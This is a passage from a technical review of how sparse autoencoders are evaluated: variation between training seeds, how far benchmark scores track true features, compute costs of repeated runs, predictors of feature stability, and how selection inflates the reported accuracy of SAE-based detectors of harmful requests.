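| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 5% | 71% | 24% |

Even pure noise gives a variant share above zero. The share exceeded 20% in fewer than 0.1% of 5,000 noise simulations, so Chanin set 20% as the threshold for reliable evidence. Seven of the 34 scores exceeded it. Three of them (mean squared error, explained variance and cosine similarity) measure nearly the same thing. The other four were the share of latents that ever fire, sae-probes with one and with five latents, and RAVEL disentanglement.

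The simulation treats all the scores from a run as independent, but a lucky seed can raise all nine together. The usual test for this design divides the variance between variants by a third of the variance between seeds, because each variant's average comes from three seeds. By chance alone, this ratio would exceed 4.1 only 5% of the time. The two sae-probes scores have ratios of about 10 and 8, so they still pass. RAVEL's ratio is about 2.9, so the evidence for it is weaker than Chanin's limit suggests.

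Some scores he excludes would pass the same test, such as KL divergence, which measures how much the reconstruction changes the model's predictions. But the test averages over nine snapshots, which removes noise that remains when a group evaluates only its finished SAE.

The winner also varied between seeds. On nine of the 34 scores, including sparse probing with one latent and SCR with ten, a different variant won with each of the three seeds. That is fewer than the roughly 13 scores expected if winners were drawn at random from the four variants, since the chance of three different winners would be 3/4 × 2/4, or 37.5%. Chanin acknowledges that chance could explain the nine cases and uses them only as an illustration.

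Nine of the 34 scores ranked the same variant first on all three seeds. If the winners were random, each score would have a one in 16 chance of doing this, so we would expect about two. Some of the nine are closely related, so they don't count as nine separate pieces of evidence. The reconstruction scores were the most consistent, ranking all four variants in the same order on every seed.

A variant that wins consistently is not always the better one. The variant with one group consistently scored better on reconstruction, while the variant with two groups consistently scored better on sae-probes with five latents. TPP with 500 latents also had a consistent winner, but that score fell as training went on, so the winner was the variant whose score had fallen least.

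Chanin lists several limits of this experiment. Three seeds are the minimum for separating the sources of variance, so the estimate of each source's share is imprecise. The experiment covers one language model, and the SAEs may still have been improving after 300 million tokens.

### Seed effects that last

Chanin warns that when many of these tests are run only once, the winner is "essentially seed-driven". This is a serious problem for a claim that one training recipe is better than another. It matters less to a group that needs one good SAE, as long as the winning SAE really is better.

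For sparse probing, much of the variation between seeds does seem to come from differences between the SAEs rather than from noise in the scoring. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs with three seeds. Probing with one latent gave a mean accuracy of 0.721, with a standard deviation of 0.026 across seeds. When Chanin scored one SAE repeatedly, the standard deviation was 0.009, so scoring noise would account for only about an eighth of the variance between seeds. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different SAEs and three seeds give a poor estimate of spread.

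If this estimate is about right, the best of ten seeds should have a real advantage of about 0.035 over the average on the same five datasets. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares agents with and without memory in small grid worlds, found a similar pattern. Detecting a gap of five percentage points required 43 training seeds with one evaluation per run, and three evaluations per run reduced that number only to 36.

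The standard deviation of explained variance between seeds in the same experiment was 0.001. The score is very repeatable, but selecting by it gains little, because the best of ten seeds would explain only about 0.0015 more of the variance than the average seed.

An advantage on five datasets might not extend to others. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, tested this for image classifiers. He trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 with identical settings but different seeds, and split the 10,000 test images into two halves. After the full 64 passes through the training data, the best quarter of networks on one half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other. The best network on the first half was not above average on the second.

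To estimate how much the networks truly differed, Jordan compared the spread in their scores with the spread that independent errors would produce. If a share ε of the networks gets image i wrong, and mistakes on different images are independent, the variance in accuracy over n images is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

Any variance beyond what the formula predicts reflects real differences in quality. For the fully trained networks, the formula predicted a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. This small excess implies that the networks' true quality varies with a standard deviation of about 0.033 points. The best of ten seeds would therefore score about 0.23 points above average on the test images, but only about 0.01 points above average on new ones.

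Jordan also found cases where differences between runs persist on new data. After four passes through the data, the true standard deviation was 0.52 points, almost as large as the observed 0.56. He also fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The true standard deviation was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one. Selecting the best run therefore brings a real gain for the larger model, but mostly fits the validation set for the smaller one. This qualifies Bethard's case for tuning seeds, which relied partly on fine-tuning experiments by Dodge and colleagues.

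A later repetition of the test gave equally mixed results. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examined networks for which software can prove that small changes to an image won't alter the prediction. It compared the share of images with such a proof on two test sets. The correlation between the two shares was at least 96.6% for networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but fell as low as 31.1% for networks trained on images of frost on Mars.

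SAEs could resemble either case. One that does well on five labelled datasets may represent concepts better in general, or it may just have good latents for the concepts in those datasets. The seed accounted for 71% of the variance in sparse probing, which used five datasets, but only 8% in sae-probes, which used 113, as we would expect if much of the luck is specific to particular concepts. One could test this directly by choosing the best seed on half of the 113 datasets and scoring it on the other half. Neither Chanin nor Korznikov and colleagues report such a test.

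### Comparing scores with known features

A validation score can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers check the scores on artificial data whose features they chose.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a large set of this kind in *SynthSAEBench*. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at once. About two thirds of the features form a hierarchy, like Plascencia's pairs but with more levels, and alternatives such as "dog" and "bird" can't occur together. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

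The main measure of quality is the mean correlation coefficient, or MCC. The Hungarian algorithm pairs decoder directions with true features, and the MCC is the average absolute cosine similarity of the pairs.

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these data, with five architectures at seven levels of sparsity. He then ran artificial versions of three SAEBench tests on them. A sparse-probing task, for example, was to predict from a few latents whether feature 1,347 was active. He measured each test's agreement with the MCC by rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the SAEs in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders.

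- Sparse probing tracked the MCC fairly well. With 16 latents, the correlation was 0.49 for single features and 0.87 for combinations such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098".
- TPP with ten latents had a correlation of −0.03, so it gave no useful information about the MCC.
- SCR had a correlation of 0.65 with ten latents, but −0.64 with 500, so at that setting better SAEs tended to get lower scores.

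Chanin also included a perfect SAE, which had the true directions and exact activations of the first 4,096 features. It scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on SCR with ten latents, so a group selecting by SCR could reject an SAE with no errors in those features. When he changed the artificial data, SCR's correlation with the MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, although each of these extra tests used only five trained SAEs and one random set of tasks.

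With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE had over 99% sparse probing accuracy on single features it could be expected to learn, even though their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Sparse probing is therefore more useful for identifying a poor SAE than for choosing between two good ones. The 35 SAEs also all had different settings, so the correlations across them don't show whether sparse probing can identify the best seed of a single configuration.

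This experiment couldn't test automated interpretation, which requires real text, or RAVEL, which requires a real language model. Chanin cautions that even a score that passes every check may have biases nobody can detect without knowing the true features.

### Does better reconstruction mean better features?

Reconstruction is the most repeatable of these scores, and many groups select by it, so how well it tracks recovery of the true features matters most. In experiments by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, it tracked recovery poorly across architectures. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC despite explaining relatively little variance. Matching Pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time, subtracting each contribution before choosing the next. They improved reconstruction by exploiting accidental overlaps between feature directions, without learning the features.

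Korznikov and colleagues ran four architectures on the same artificial data and got a different ranking. At the sparser of their two settings, the architectures came in the same order for explained variance as for feature recovery:

| Architecture | Explained variance | Feature recovery |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 |

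Here the Matryoshka SAE was worst on both measures. The two groups used different training settings and measured recovery differently. Korznikov and colleagues averaged the highest cosine similarity between true and learned features, without one-to-one matching. Until someone finds out which difference matters, explained variance is a doubtful basis for choosing between architectures.

In the main artificial experiment in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, explained variance gave no reason to prefer the SAE that recovered the most features. The data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, some much more common than others, and each SAE had 3,200 latents. All four architectures explained about 71% of the variance, but the TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

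Korznikov and colleagues consider this an easy test because the features occur independently, unlike those in a real model. But it is hard in another way, because random directions overlap nearly three times as much in 100 dimensions as in 768. The exact recovery rates may therefore not carry over to language models. On real activations, TopK scored about as close to the random baselines as the other architectures did, so its advantage doesn't seem to carry over.

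### What a partly random SAE can score

On a real language model, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with three partly random baselines. In one, the decoder directions keep their random starting values, and in another the encoder directions do. In a third, the soft-frozen decoder, each decoder direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three seeds:

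| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, 1 latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

In automated interpretation, the fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the best baseline scored 0.87. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs and that the standard scores aren't enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

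The word "match" is too strong, because the paper's summary compares the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each score. The frozen decoder did best on sparse probing and the soft-frozen decoder on explained variance and RAVEL, so no single baseline is close on everything. This is best-of-N selection applied to the baselines, and it makes them look better. The paper's significance tests also favour the trained SAEs in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for RAVEL. With three seeds per SAE, a result that isn't significant doesn't show that two SAEs are equal.

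The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds, because training can turn each latent a good part of the way towards a real feature. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. A stricter limit of 0.95 reduces the possible cosine to about 0.31, but the RAVEL score still fell only to 0.681, so this movement explains at most part of the result.

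Chanin's fully random SAE, in which neither half was trained, scored well below a trained SAE on all six evaluations, for example 0.291 against 0.697 on RAVEL. The scores therefore distinguish a trained SAE from an entirely random one, but they are much less sensitive to whether training shaped both halves.

Chanin also shuffled the decoder directions of a trained SAE, so that every latent added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. The scores for sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretation barely changed, because these methods use only the encoder. The RAVEL score fell to 0.290. A group that wants to edit a model's behaviour therefore can't tell from an SAE's sae-probes score whether the edits will work, even though sae-probes is the most reliable of the scores apart from reconstruction.

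### How different two SAEs must be

Scores agree much better on large differences between SAEs than on small ones. Chanin also compared BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, each with 50 and with 100 active latents. The spread between these four SAEs was five to seven times the fluctuation along a single training run on sae-probes, 1.8 times for automated interpretation, and 14 times for mean squared error. The average rank correlation between pairs of scores was 0.44 for these SAEs, but only 0.08 for the four similar Matryoshka variants. When SAEs are that similar, the choice of score largely determines which one ranks first. Chanin trained the four very different SAEs with only one seed each, so he couldn't measure how much of the spread between them came from the random seed.

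The score difference a group needs also depends on the claim it wants to make. If it scores two finished SAEs once each, it needs a difference of about 0.035 to claim that one is better at sparse probing with one latent. To claim that one recipe is better than another, it must allow for the variation between seeds. With a standard deviation of 0.026, single runs of two equally good recipes will differ by more than 0.07 about 5% of the time. That threshold falls to about 0.06 with three runs of each recipe and about 0.04 with five.

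In practice, the gaps are often smaller. In the three-seed results from Korznikov and colleagues, BatchTopK scored 0.721 on sparse probing and JumpReLU scored 0.704. If that 0.017 gap were real, a group would need about 45 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting it. JumpReLU had the higher score on a later layer of the same model and on a layer of Llama 3 8B.

The same problem arises with image generators. *The FID Lottery* (2026) found that changing the seed moved a standard quality score about as much as 100,000 extra training steps. It also notes that the smallest detectable gap shrinks with the square root of the number of seeds, so halving it takes four times as many runs.

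Comparing explained variance takes far fewer runs, since a gap of 0.004 between two single runs would be larger than normal seed variation. It is a reasonable choice for a group that wants accurate reconstructions. For a group that wants latents to match concepts, sae-probes has the best evidence, but mainly for choosing between SAEs that differ in architecture or sparsity. The evidence doesn't yet show that it can find the best of several seeds.

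## What repeated training costs and what can replace it

Measuring the variation between seeds takes several runs of the same configuration, and groups that do only one usually do so to save compute. How well this justifies a single run depends on the project, because a second run repeats only part of the work. A group runs the language model to collect activations, trains the SAE on them, and evaluates the result. A new seed requires new training and evaluation but can reuse the activations.

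### What each step costs

Collecting activations can take far more GPU time than training an SAE. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification*, trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on models that process images and text. Training one took about 28 minutes on a single A6000 graphics processor (GPU). Collecting activations from 322,000 examples took about 15 hours on four A6000s, or about 60 GPU-hours. Training with nine more seeds would have added only about four GPU-hours.

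That ratio is unusually favourable. Park and colleagues averaged the activations for each example into one vector, so the model had to process a whole image and its text to produce one training vector. When an SAE is trained on individual tokens, each token supplies a training vector, so collection is a smaller part of the total.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports training times for SAEs of this second kind, with about 33,000 latents, on Gemma 2 2B. Training each one on an H100, a faster GPU, took about 3 hours for 300 million tokens or 12 hours for 1.5 billion, including the time to run Gemma. Chanin trained 16 of them in about 84 H100-hours, but estimates that evaluating them took 500 to 650.

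Most of that evaluation time went to scoring unfinished SAEs. Chanin scored 28 snapshots of each long run and 11 of each short one, 244 in all, so each full evaluation took 2.0 to 2.7 hours. Scoring only the 16 finished SAEs would have taken 33 to 43 hours, about half the time it took to train them.

He used one seed for each of the four long runs because he considered more "too expensive". Training two more seeds for each would have taken 96 H100-hours, and evaluating them once at the end would have taken about 20 more. Evaluating all their snapshots instead would have taken roughly 460 to 600 hours. He needed snapshots to see how scores change during training, but a group comparing finished SAEs does not need them.

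Evaluation time also depends on which scores are used. The reconstruction scores and sae-probes took 5 to 15 minutes once the activations were saved, whereas sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP took 20 to 40 minutes each. Since sae-probes was also the most reliable score apart from reconstruction, a group can save time on extra seeds without using less reliable scores.

In some projects, the SAE takes up a small share of the compute. *SAFER* reports about 15 GPU-hours for SAE training and feature extraction, 150 for its own reward models and 270 for baselines, all on RTX 4090D GPUs. Repeating the SAE work with two more seeds would have added 30 GPU-hours to the total of 435, or 7%. But the project used the SAE's features to choose training data for new reward models, so repeating the whole experiment for each seed would also repeat much of the 150 GPU-hours spent on those models.

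### Sharing activations between seeds

Whether a group can store its activations depends on how many vectors it needs. At two bytes per number, the averaged vectors from Park and colleagues would take up about 2.6 gigabytes. Chanin's short runs used 300 million vectors of 2,304 numbers, which would need about 1.4 terabytes, and his long runs would need about 7 terabytes.

A group without that much storage can train several seeds at once, using each batch of activations for all of them before discarding it. As a rough rule, running a model takes two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and training takes six. The part of Gemma that produces Chanin's activations has about 1 billion parameters, and each SAE has about 150 million. One seed therefore takes about 2.9 billion operations per token, and three seeds sharing activations take about 4.7 billion, or 1.6 times as many. For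 an SAE eight times as wide, three seeds would take about 2.6 times as many operations as one, so sharing would save a much smaller share of the computation.

Side-by-side training gives every seed the same data in the same order, so the results differ only because of the starting weights. They may therefore agree more than the results of fully independent runs would. If the group stores the activations, it can avoid this problem by shuffling them differently for each seed.

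### How to divide twelve runs

A fixed budget still leaves a choice between trying more configurations and repeating fewer of them. Suppose a group can afford 12 runs, with standard deviations of 0.010 from configuration, 0.010 from seed and 0.020 from evaluation noise, as in the earlier example. It tries K configurations with m seeds each and keeps the configuration with the highest mean score. The standard deviation of those means, and the expected gain from choosing a better configuration, are

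$$\sigma_m = \sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \frac{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_e^2}{m}}, \qquad \text{gain} = c(K)\,\frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_m}$$

The winning configuration's mean score exceeds the overall average by c(K)σ_m. This excess minus the gain is how much that score overstates what the configuration will achieve with a new seed.

| Plan | Gain from configuration | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 12 configurations, 1 seed each | 0.0067 | 0.033 |
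| 6 configurations, 2 seeds each | 0.0068 | 0.017 |
| 4 configurations, 3 seeds each | 0.0063 | 0.011 |
| 3 configurations, 4 seeds each | 0.0056 | 0.007 |
| 9 configurations, 1 seed each, then 3 new seeds of the winner | 0.0061 | 0 |

Training 12 configurations once each finds settings hardly better than those found by training four of them three times each, and the winning score overstates how good the chosen configuration is by about three times as much. Even a group that only wants one good SAE loses little by repeating runs. The winner of 12 single runs would be about 0.013 better than average, while the best-scoring seed of the best of four configurations would be about 0.012 better.

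The last plan is to retrain only the finalist and report the mean of the three new runs. That mean has no upward bias, but it is still imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.013.

Trying more configurations is more worthwhile when the settings have a larger effect on the score. If the standard deviation due to configuration were 0.030, training 12 configurations once each would gain 0.039, while training four configurations with three seeds each would gain 0.028.

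These figures assume that errors are independent between runs. An error shared by all 12 runs doesn't affect the choice. But if the validation examples happen to favour one configuration, they raise the scores of all its seeds, and averaging over the seeds doesn't remove the error. If all the evaluation noise were of this kind, the plan with four configurations would gain only 0.0045 and overstate by 0.019. Scoring the finalist's new runs on new examples protects against this.

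### Stopping weak runs early

A group can also save time by training every candidate briefly and finishing only the most promising ones. Twelve of Chanin's short runs took about 36 H100-hours. Stopping all 12 after a fifth of their training and finishing the best four would take about 17 hours. The 19 hours saved would allow six more full runs, enough to retrain two finalists with three new seeds each.

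This works only if early scores predict final ones. Early scores should identify runs that have failed outright, and they may also separate very different SAEs, as sae-probes did throughout training in Chanin's four long runs. Dropping a run that scores close to the best is riskier. A run with a low learning rate may start slowly and finish ahead. Chanin also lowered the learning rate over the last fifth of every run, so an early score doesn't reflect the benefit of that stage.

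Some scores are unsuitable for early stopping because they get worse with training. SCR with ten latents fell by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens in Chanin's two BatchTopK SAEs, but rose slightly in the Matryoshka SAE with 50 active latents. An early comparison on this score would give the BatchTopK SAEs an advantage that shrinks as training continues.

Runs that a group stops early still count towards N, because readers need to know how many candidates the group started with. The scores from these runs don't belong in the distribution of final scores.

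### Small seed studies and public SAEs

When retraining the main SAE would take too much compute, a group can measure seed variation on a smaller one. This gives a rough idea of how large a score difference has to be before it is unlikely to come from the seed alone. The smaller SAE is a less reliable guide to feature overlap, which fell as SAEs became wider in the experiments by Paulo and Belrose, so it is likely to make the large one look more reproducible than it is.

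Using a public SAE avoids training altogether, and sometimes evaluation too. When Chanin rescored one Gemma Scope SAE, eight of the nine scores he compared were within 0.012 of the published ones. The exception was SCR with 500 latents, which differed by 0.042.

But a public suite doesn't necessarily show how much its SAEs depend on the seed. Gemma Scope covers many layers and widths but reportedly used one seed throughout, so someone who finds an interesting latent can't use the suite to check whether it also appears in an SAE trained with a different seed.

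Chanin has published the SAEs from his audit, including four Matryoshka variants with three seeds each. To his knowledge, these variants use the same method for choosing nested groups as the Matryoshka SAEs in Gemma Scope 2. That makes them a useful small seed study for this design, although they cover only one layer of Gemma 2 2B.

### Predicting stability from one run

If researchers could tell from a single run which latents would recur across seeds, they would not need to train more SAEs to check. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tested this on Pythia 70M in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents for up to 1 billion tokens, using three seeds at each of three sparsity levels.

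They called a latent stable if both other seeds had a latent with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 to it, and unstable if neither did. They left out latents with a match in only one of the two. These are the results at 1 billion tokens, with one seed as the reference:

| Active latents (k) | Stable share of all latents | Prediction score (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64.2% | 0.868 |
| 128 | 55.7% | 0.863 |
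| 256 | 3.4% | 0.708 |

The AUROC is the chance that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen stable latent above a randomly chosen unstable one. Guessing would score 0.5.

At k = 256, about 69% of the latents were dead. Of those that fired, only about 16% were stable. This setting is extreme because it uses 256 active latents to reconstruct an activation vector of only 512 numbers, so the low share may not generalize to SAEs with the usual sparsity.

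Among the latents that Lim and colleagues classified as stable or unstable, the stable share also depended on training length, rising from 15% at 50 million tokens to 76% at 1 billion. It followed an S-shaped curve at k = 64 and k = 128 but stayed near zero throughout training at k = 256. A group that stops its seed study early could therefore badly underestimate how reproducible the finished SAE will be.

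The predictor uses six measurements from one SAE:

- how often the latent fires
- its average value when it fires
- how much the reconstruction error rises without it
- the length of its encoder direction
- its encoder bias
- neighbor crowding, the average cosine between its decoder direction and the ten nearest in the same SAE.

Lim and colleagues combined these measurements in a logistic regression, after excluding latents that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens. At k = 64, the average AUROC across the three seeds was 0.869, compared with 0.610 for firing frequency alone. Crowding had the highest AUROC of any single measurement, at 0.816, and reconstruction contribution had 0.802. Removing crowding from the full predictor lowered its AUROC by 0.032, while removing average activation lowered it by 0.037.

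An AUROC of 0.869 makes the predictor useful for filtering latents, but not reliable enough to test each one. Suppose 76% of latents are stable, and the predictor's scores for stable and unstable latents follow normal distributions with equal spread. A cut-off that keeps 90% of the stable latents would also keep about 38% of the unstable ones. About 88% of the remaining latents would be stable, up from 76% before filtering.

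The published score also excludes the hardest cases. On Pythia 160M, roughly 16% of the latents that fired often enough were left unclassified, some because they had a match in only one of the other two seeds. A group using the predictor on a new SAE would have to judge such latents too.

Lim and colleagues found that isolated latents were less stable than those in crowded regions. They had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to give an SAE more ways to place its directions. One possible explanation was that a latent in a crowded region is likely to have a similar direction in another SAE, even if the two respond to different things. To check this, they compared the values of matched latents across tokens. The median correlation was 0.90 overall and 0.95 in the most crowded tenth, but at most 0.03 for the second-best match. The matched latents therefore seem to respond to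 the same inputs.

This is hard to reconcile with the artificial data of Gerasimov and colleagues, in which packing 20 features into a plane made them unstable. One possible explanation, which neither study tests, is that the crowding in Pythia comes from groups of related features that training recovers reliably, while an SAE could divide up the features in the plane in many equally good ways. If so, crowding could predict stability in most of an SAE but not in regions like that plane.

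### Where the predictor applies

The predictor works well on new seeds of the same SAE and on larger models in the same family. Lim and colleagues fitted it on Pythia 70M and applied it to other SAEs at k = 64, after rescaling the measurements to each new SAE's averages and spreads. They compared its score with that of a predictor fitted directly to the new SAE.

| New model | Tokens | Transferred predictor | Fitted to the new SAE |
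|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 1 billion | 0.846 | 0.852 |
| Pythia 410M | 500 million | 0.819 | 0.831 |
| GPT-2 small | 500 million | 0.772 | 0.823 |

Rescaling requires no extra seeds, and it was essential for GPT-2. Without it, the AUROC was 0.414, worse than guessing, because the reconstruction measurement varied 142 times as much in GPT-2 as in Pythia 70M and dominated the prediction.

A group can't save much by fitting the predictor on short runs. When Lim and colleagues fitted it at 50 million tokens and applied it at 1 billion, its AUROC was at most 0.697. Someone therefore has to train several seeds at least once for about as long as the target SAE.

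The predictor was tested only on TopK SAEs, at one layer per model, with every seed given the data in the same order. It has not been shown to work on JumpReLU SAEs, such as the Gemma Scope SAE that Chanin rescored, though it would be most useful for a one-seed suite like Gemma Scope. A reasonable test would be to train JumpReLU SAEs with three different seeds at one layer of Gemma 2 2B and compare the predictions with the actual matches across seeds.

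The predictor estimates only whether another run will have a similar latent, not whether removing that latent would have the same effect as removing the original. It also doesn't estimate how much validation scores vary between seeds, so it can't replace repeated runs when a group recommends a training recipe.

### When compute is a real barrier

Saving compute is a poor reason to train only one seed for SAEs like those of Park and colleagues. Two more seeds would have taken less than an hour of GPU time, after 60 GPU-hours of collecting activations. The same is true of the SAE stage in *SAFER*, but not of retraining reward models for every seed. At the size of Chanin's short runs, three seeds of one configuration take about nine H100-hours to train and six to eight to evaluate. A group with enough compute to search 12 configurations at that size also has enough to train its chosen configuration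 on more seeds.

The compute needed for repeated training is a real barrier for very large SAEs, such as the one with 16 million latents that Gao and colleagues trained, and sharing activations between runs would save relatively little at that width. It is also a barrier for a suite that covers every layer at several widths, where using three seeds would nearly triple the training compute.

A group doesn't have to repeat every training run. If a suite has one SAE at each of 26 layers, and each takes the same compute to train, two more seeds at one layer add about 8% to the total compute. A middle layer would be a sensible choice, since feature overlap hardly varied between the middle layers in Paulo and Belrose's Pythia experiments. The early layers and the last one would need their own repeats.

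## How far selection inflates reported safety results

Suppose a group trains ten SAEs and builds a detector of harmful requests on each one. Every detector truly catches 90% of harmful requests. The group tests each detector on a separate set of 50 harmful validation requests. The average detector should catch 45, but the best of the ten should catch about 48. If the group reports that best score, its detector will seem to miss 4% of harmful requests when it actually misses 10%.

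A fresh set of 50 cases would remove this bias, but the result would still be imprecise. If a detector catches 45 out of 50, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate runs from about 79% to 96%. Using more cases reduces both the bias and the imprecision. With 1,000 harmful cases per detector, the best of ten would seem to miss about 8.6%, which is much closer to the true rate.

Groups usually run every detector on the same cases, which also reduces the bias. If the detectors shared three quarters of the variance in their scores, the best one would catch about 46.5 of the 50, for an apparent miss rate of 7%.

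### Why safety evaluations are vulnerable

The bias in the miss rate depends on the number of harmful cases, so adding harmless ones does not reduce it. Harmful cases are often scarce. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, a group has to label about 50,000 messages to find 50. Many groups therefore write harmful examples themselves or take them from public benchmarks, and these may differ from the harmful messages that occur in actual use.

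Researchers also tend to use the same few labels to choose the SAE, the layer of the language model, the latents, and the score threshold for raising an alarm. Chance can inflate results most when choosing latents. Suppose a group picks the latent with the highest AUROC for separating 50 harmful requests from 50 harmless ones. Even if all 16,384 latents were useless, the best would have an AUROC of about 0.73, assuming that they vary independently and fire often enough to rank every request.

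Choosing the threshold adds a smaller bias. A group can set it just low enough to catch all 50 harmful validation cases, which gives a measured miss rate of zero. But a new harmful request has a one in 51 chance of scoring lower than all 50, so the true miss rate will average about 2%.

### Choosing on validation data and comparing on test data

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, designed a comparison that keeps this kind of luck out of the reported score. They tested whether SAEs help someone who already has good ways to build a classifier, using the same 113 yes-or-no tasks as sae-probes. One task is to tell from Gemma 2 9B's activations whether a headline appeared on a front page. Few of the tasks concern safety, but safety researchers use the same type of classifier, called a probe, to look for signs of harmful behaviour.

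Their design, which they call a "quiver of arrows", works as follows:

1. Train probes on the raw activations with five standard methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network, and try ten settings for each.
2. Keep the probe with the highest AUROC on validation data.
3. Score that probe on test data.
4. Add SAE probes to the candidates, choose again on validation data, and see whether the test score rises.

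The SAE probes use sparse probing with 16 or 128 latents.

With plenty of balanced training data, an SAE probe scored highest on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. Noise in the validation scores can cause this. Suppose the best ordinary probe has a true AUROC of 0.90 and the SAE probe 0.89, and validation noise shifts each score independently with a standard deviation of 0.01. The SAE probe will then be selected about 24% of the time. Adding it raises the selected probe's average validation score from 0.900 to 0.902, while the average test score falls from 0.900 to 0.898. A group that reported validation scores would therefore count the SAE probe as an improvement.

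Kantamneni and colleagues also tried conditions where they expected SAEs to help. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, and they made one class much rarer than the other. They chose SAE probes by validation score for up to 40 datasets under these conditions, but the average test score still did not improve.

Two choices in the study could have biased the result. The researchers narrowed down the public Gemma Scope SAEs by their average test score over all the datasets, which favours the SAEs and so can't explain a negative result for them. This bias should also be tiny, because the average covers 113 datasets with a mean of 1,945 test examples each. The researchers also worked at the layer where the ordinary probes did best, which may favour those probes. The core results were similar on Llama 3.1 8B with a different set of SAEs.

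The design works only if the validation data resemble the test data. When Kantamneni and colleagues deliberately mislabelled some training examples, the validation labels were wrong too, so they skipped selection and compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. They made the same comparison on eight tasks where the test text differed from the training text, for example because they had changed its language. The SAE probe often lost more accuracy than logistic regression.

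### Settings chosen with unsafe examples

The detectors in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* learn only from safe text, so that they might recognise new kinds of harm. The simpler of its two main methods works like this:

1. Encode the language model's safe responses with an SAE and sort the results into N clusters.
2. Keep only the k latents that fire most often on safe responses.
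3. Encode each new response and measure its distance from the centre of the nearest cluster, using only those latents.
4. Treat a large distance as a warning sign.

The detector never trains on unsafe responses, but the researchers used them to choose its settings. For each language model, they tried three values of N and five of k and selected by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples. They describe setting aside 20% of the safe data for evaluation but don't mention a separate validation set for choosing the settings.

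Sampling luck probably added little to the scores. The evaluation used about 314,000 unsafe responses and 41,000 safe ones. If these were independent, choosing the best of 15 settings would raise the AUROC by a few thousandths at most. The effect could be somewhat larger because many of the attacks are variations on the same requests.

The more serious problem is that a group without unsafe examples could not make the same choice. For Ministral 8B, the published AUROC of 0.914 depends on using 50 clusters. With 25, 100, 200 or 500 clusters, it is between 0.767 and 0.774, and with ten it is 0.879. Choosing among these six settings at random would give 0.81 on average. A fresh test set would not reveal this, because the detector with 50 clusters may be as good as reported. The group would need a way to choose the number of clusters from safe data alone. The other models were less sensitive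 to this setting, and for LLaMA3 8B the AUROC ranged from 0.876 to 0.936.

The researchers compared SAEs trained with different sparsity penalties, and in some cases for different lengths of time, on four language models. For each model, the SAE used for the main results had the highest AUROC of the three to five they tried. For GPT-oss, it scored 0.900, compared with 0.832 and 0.846 for the others. If AUROC had played no part in the choice and the SAEs were equally good, the chosen SAE would score highest on all four models about once in 300 times.

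The researchers may have picked these SAEs for their AUROC. But in this comparison they kept N and k fixed at the values they had chosen for the main detector. Those values may suit the SAE they were using at the time, so the other SAEs could do better with their own settings. The published scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

Changing the layer can also have a large effect. On LLaMA3 8B, the AUROC for one group of attacks was 0.956 at layer 25, which the main results use, and 0.799 at layer 24. The researchers report that they did not tune the layer by AUROC. Their Gemma 4 26B results support this, since the layer they used ranked fifth of the six they tested.

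Each layer in that comparison had one SAE, so some of the difference between neighbouring layers could come from the training seed. The main results average over five seeds, but for this detector those seeds change only the clustering, so its published standard deviation of 0.000 does not measure variation between SAEs. Training an SAE took less than five minutes on a single older GPU, and running the detector took about ten. Training five more SAEs and running the detector on each would have added little more than an hour per language model.

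### Test cases chosen because they fooled the model

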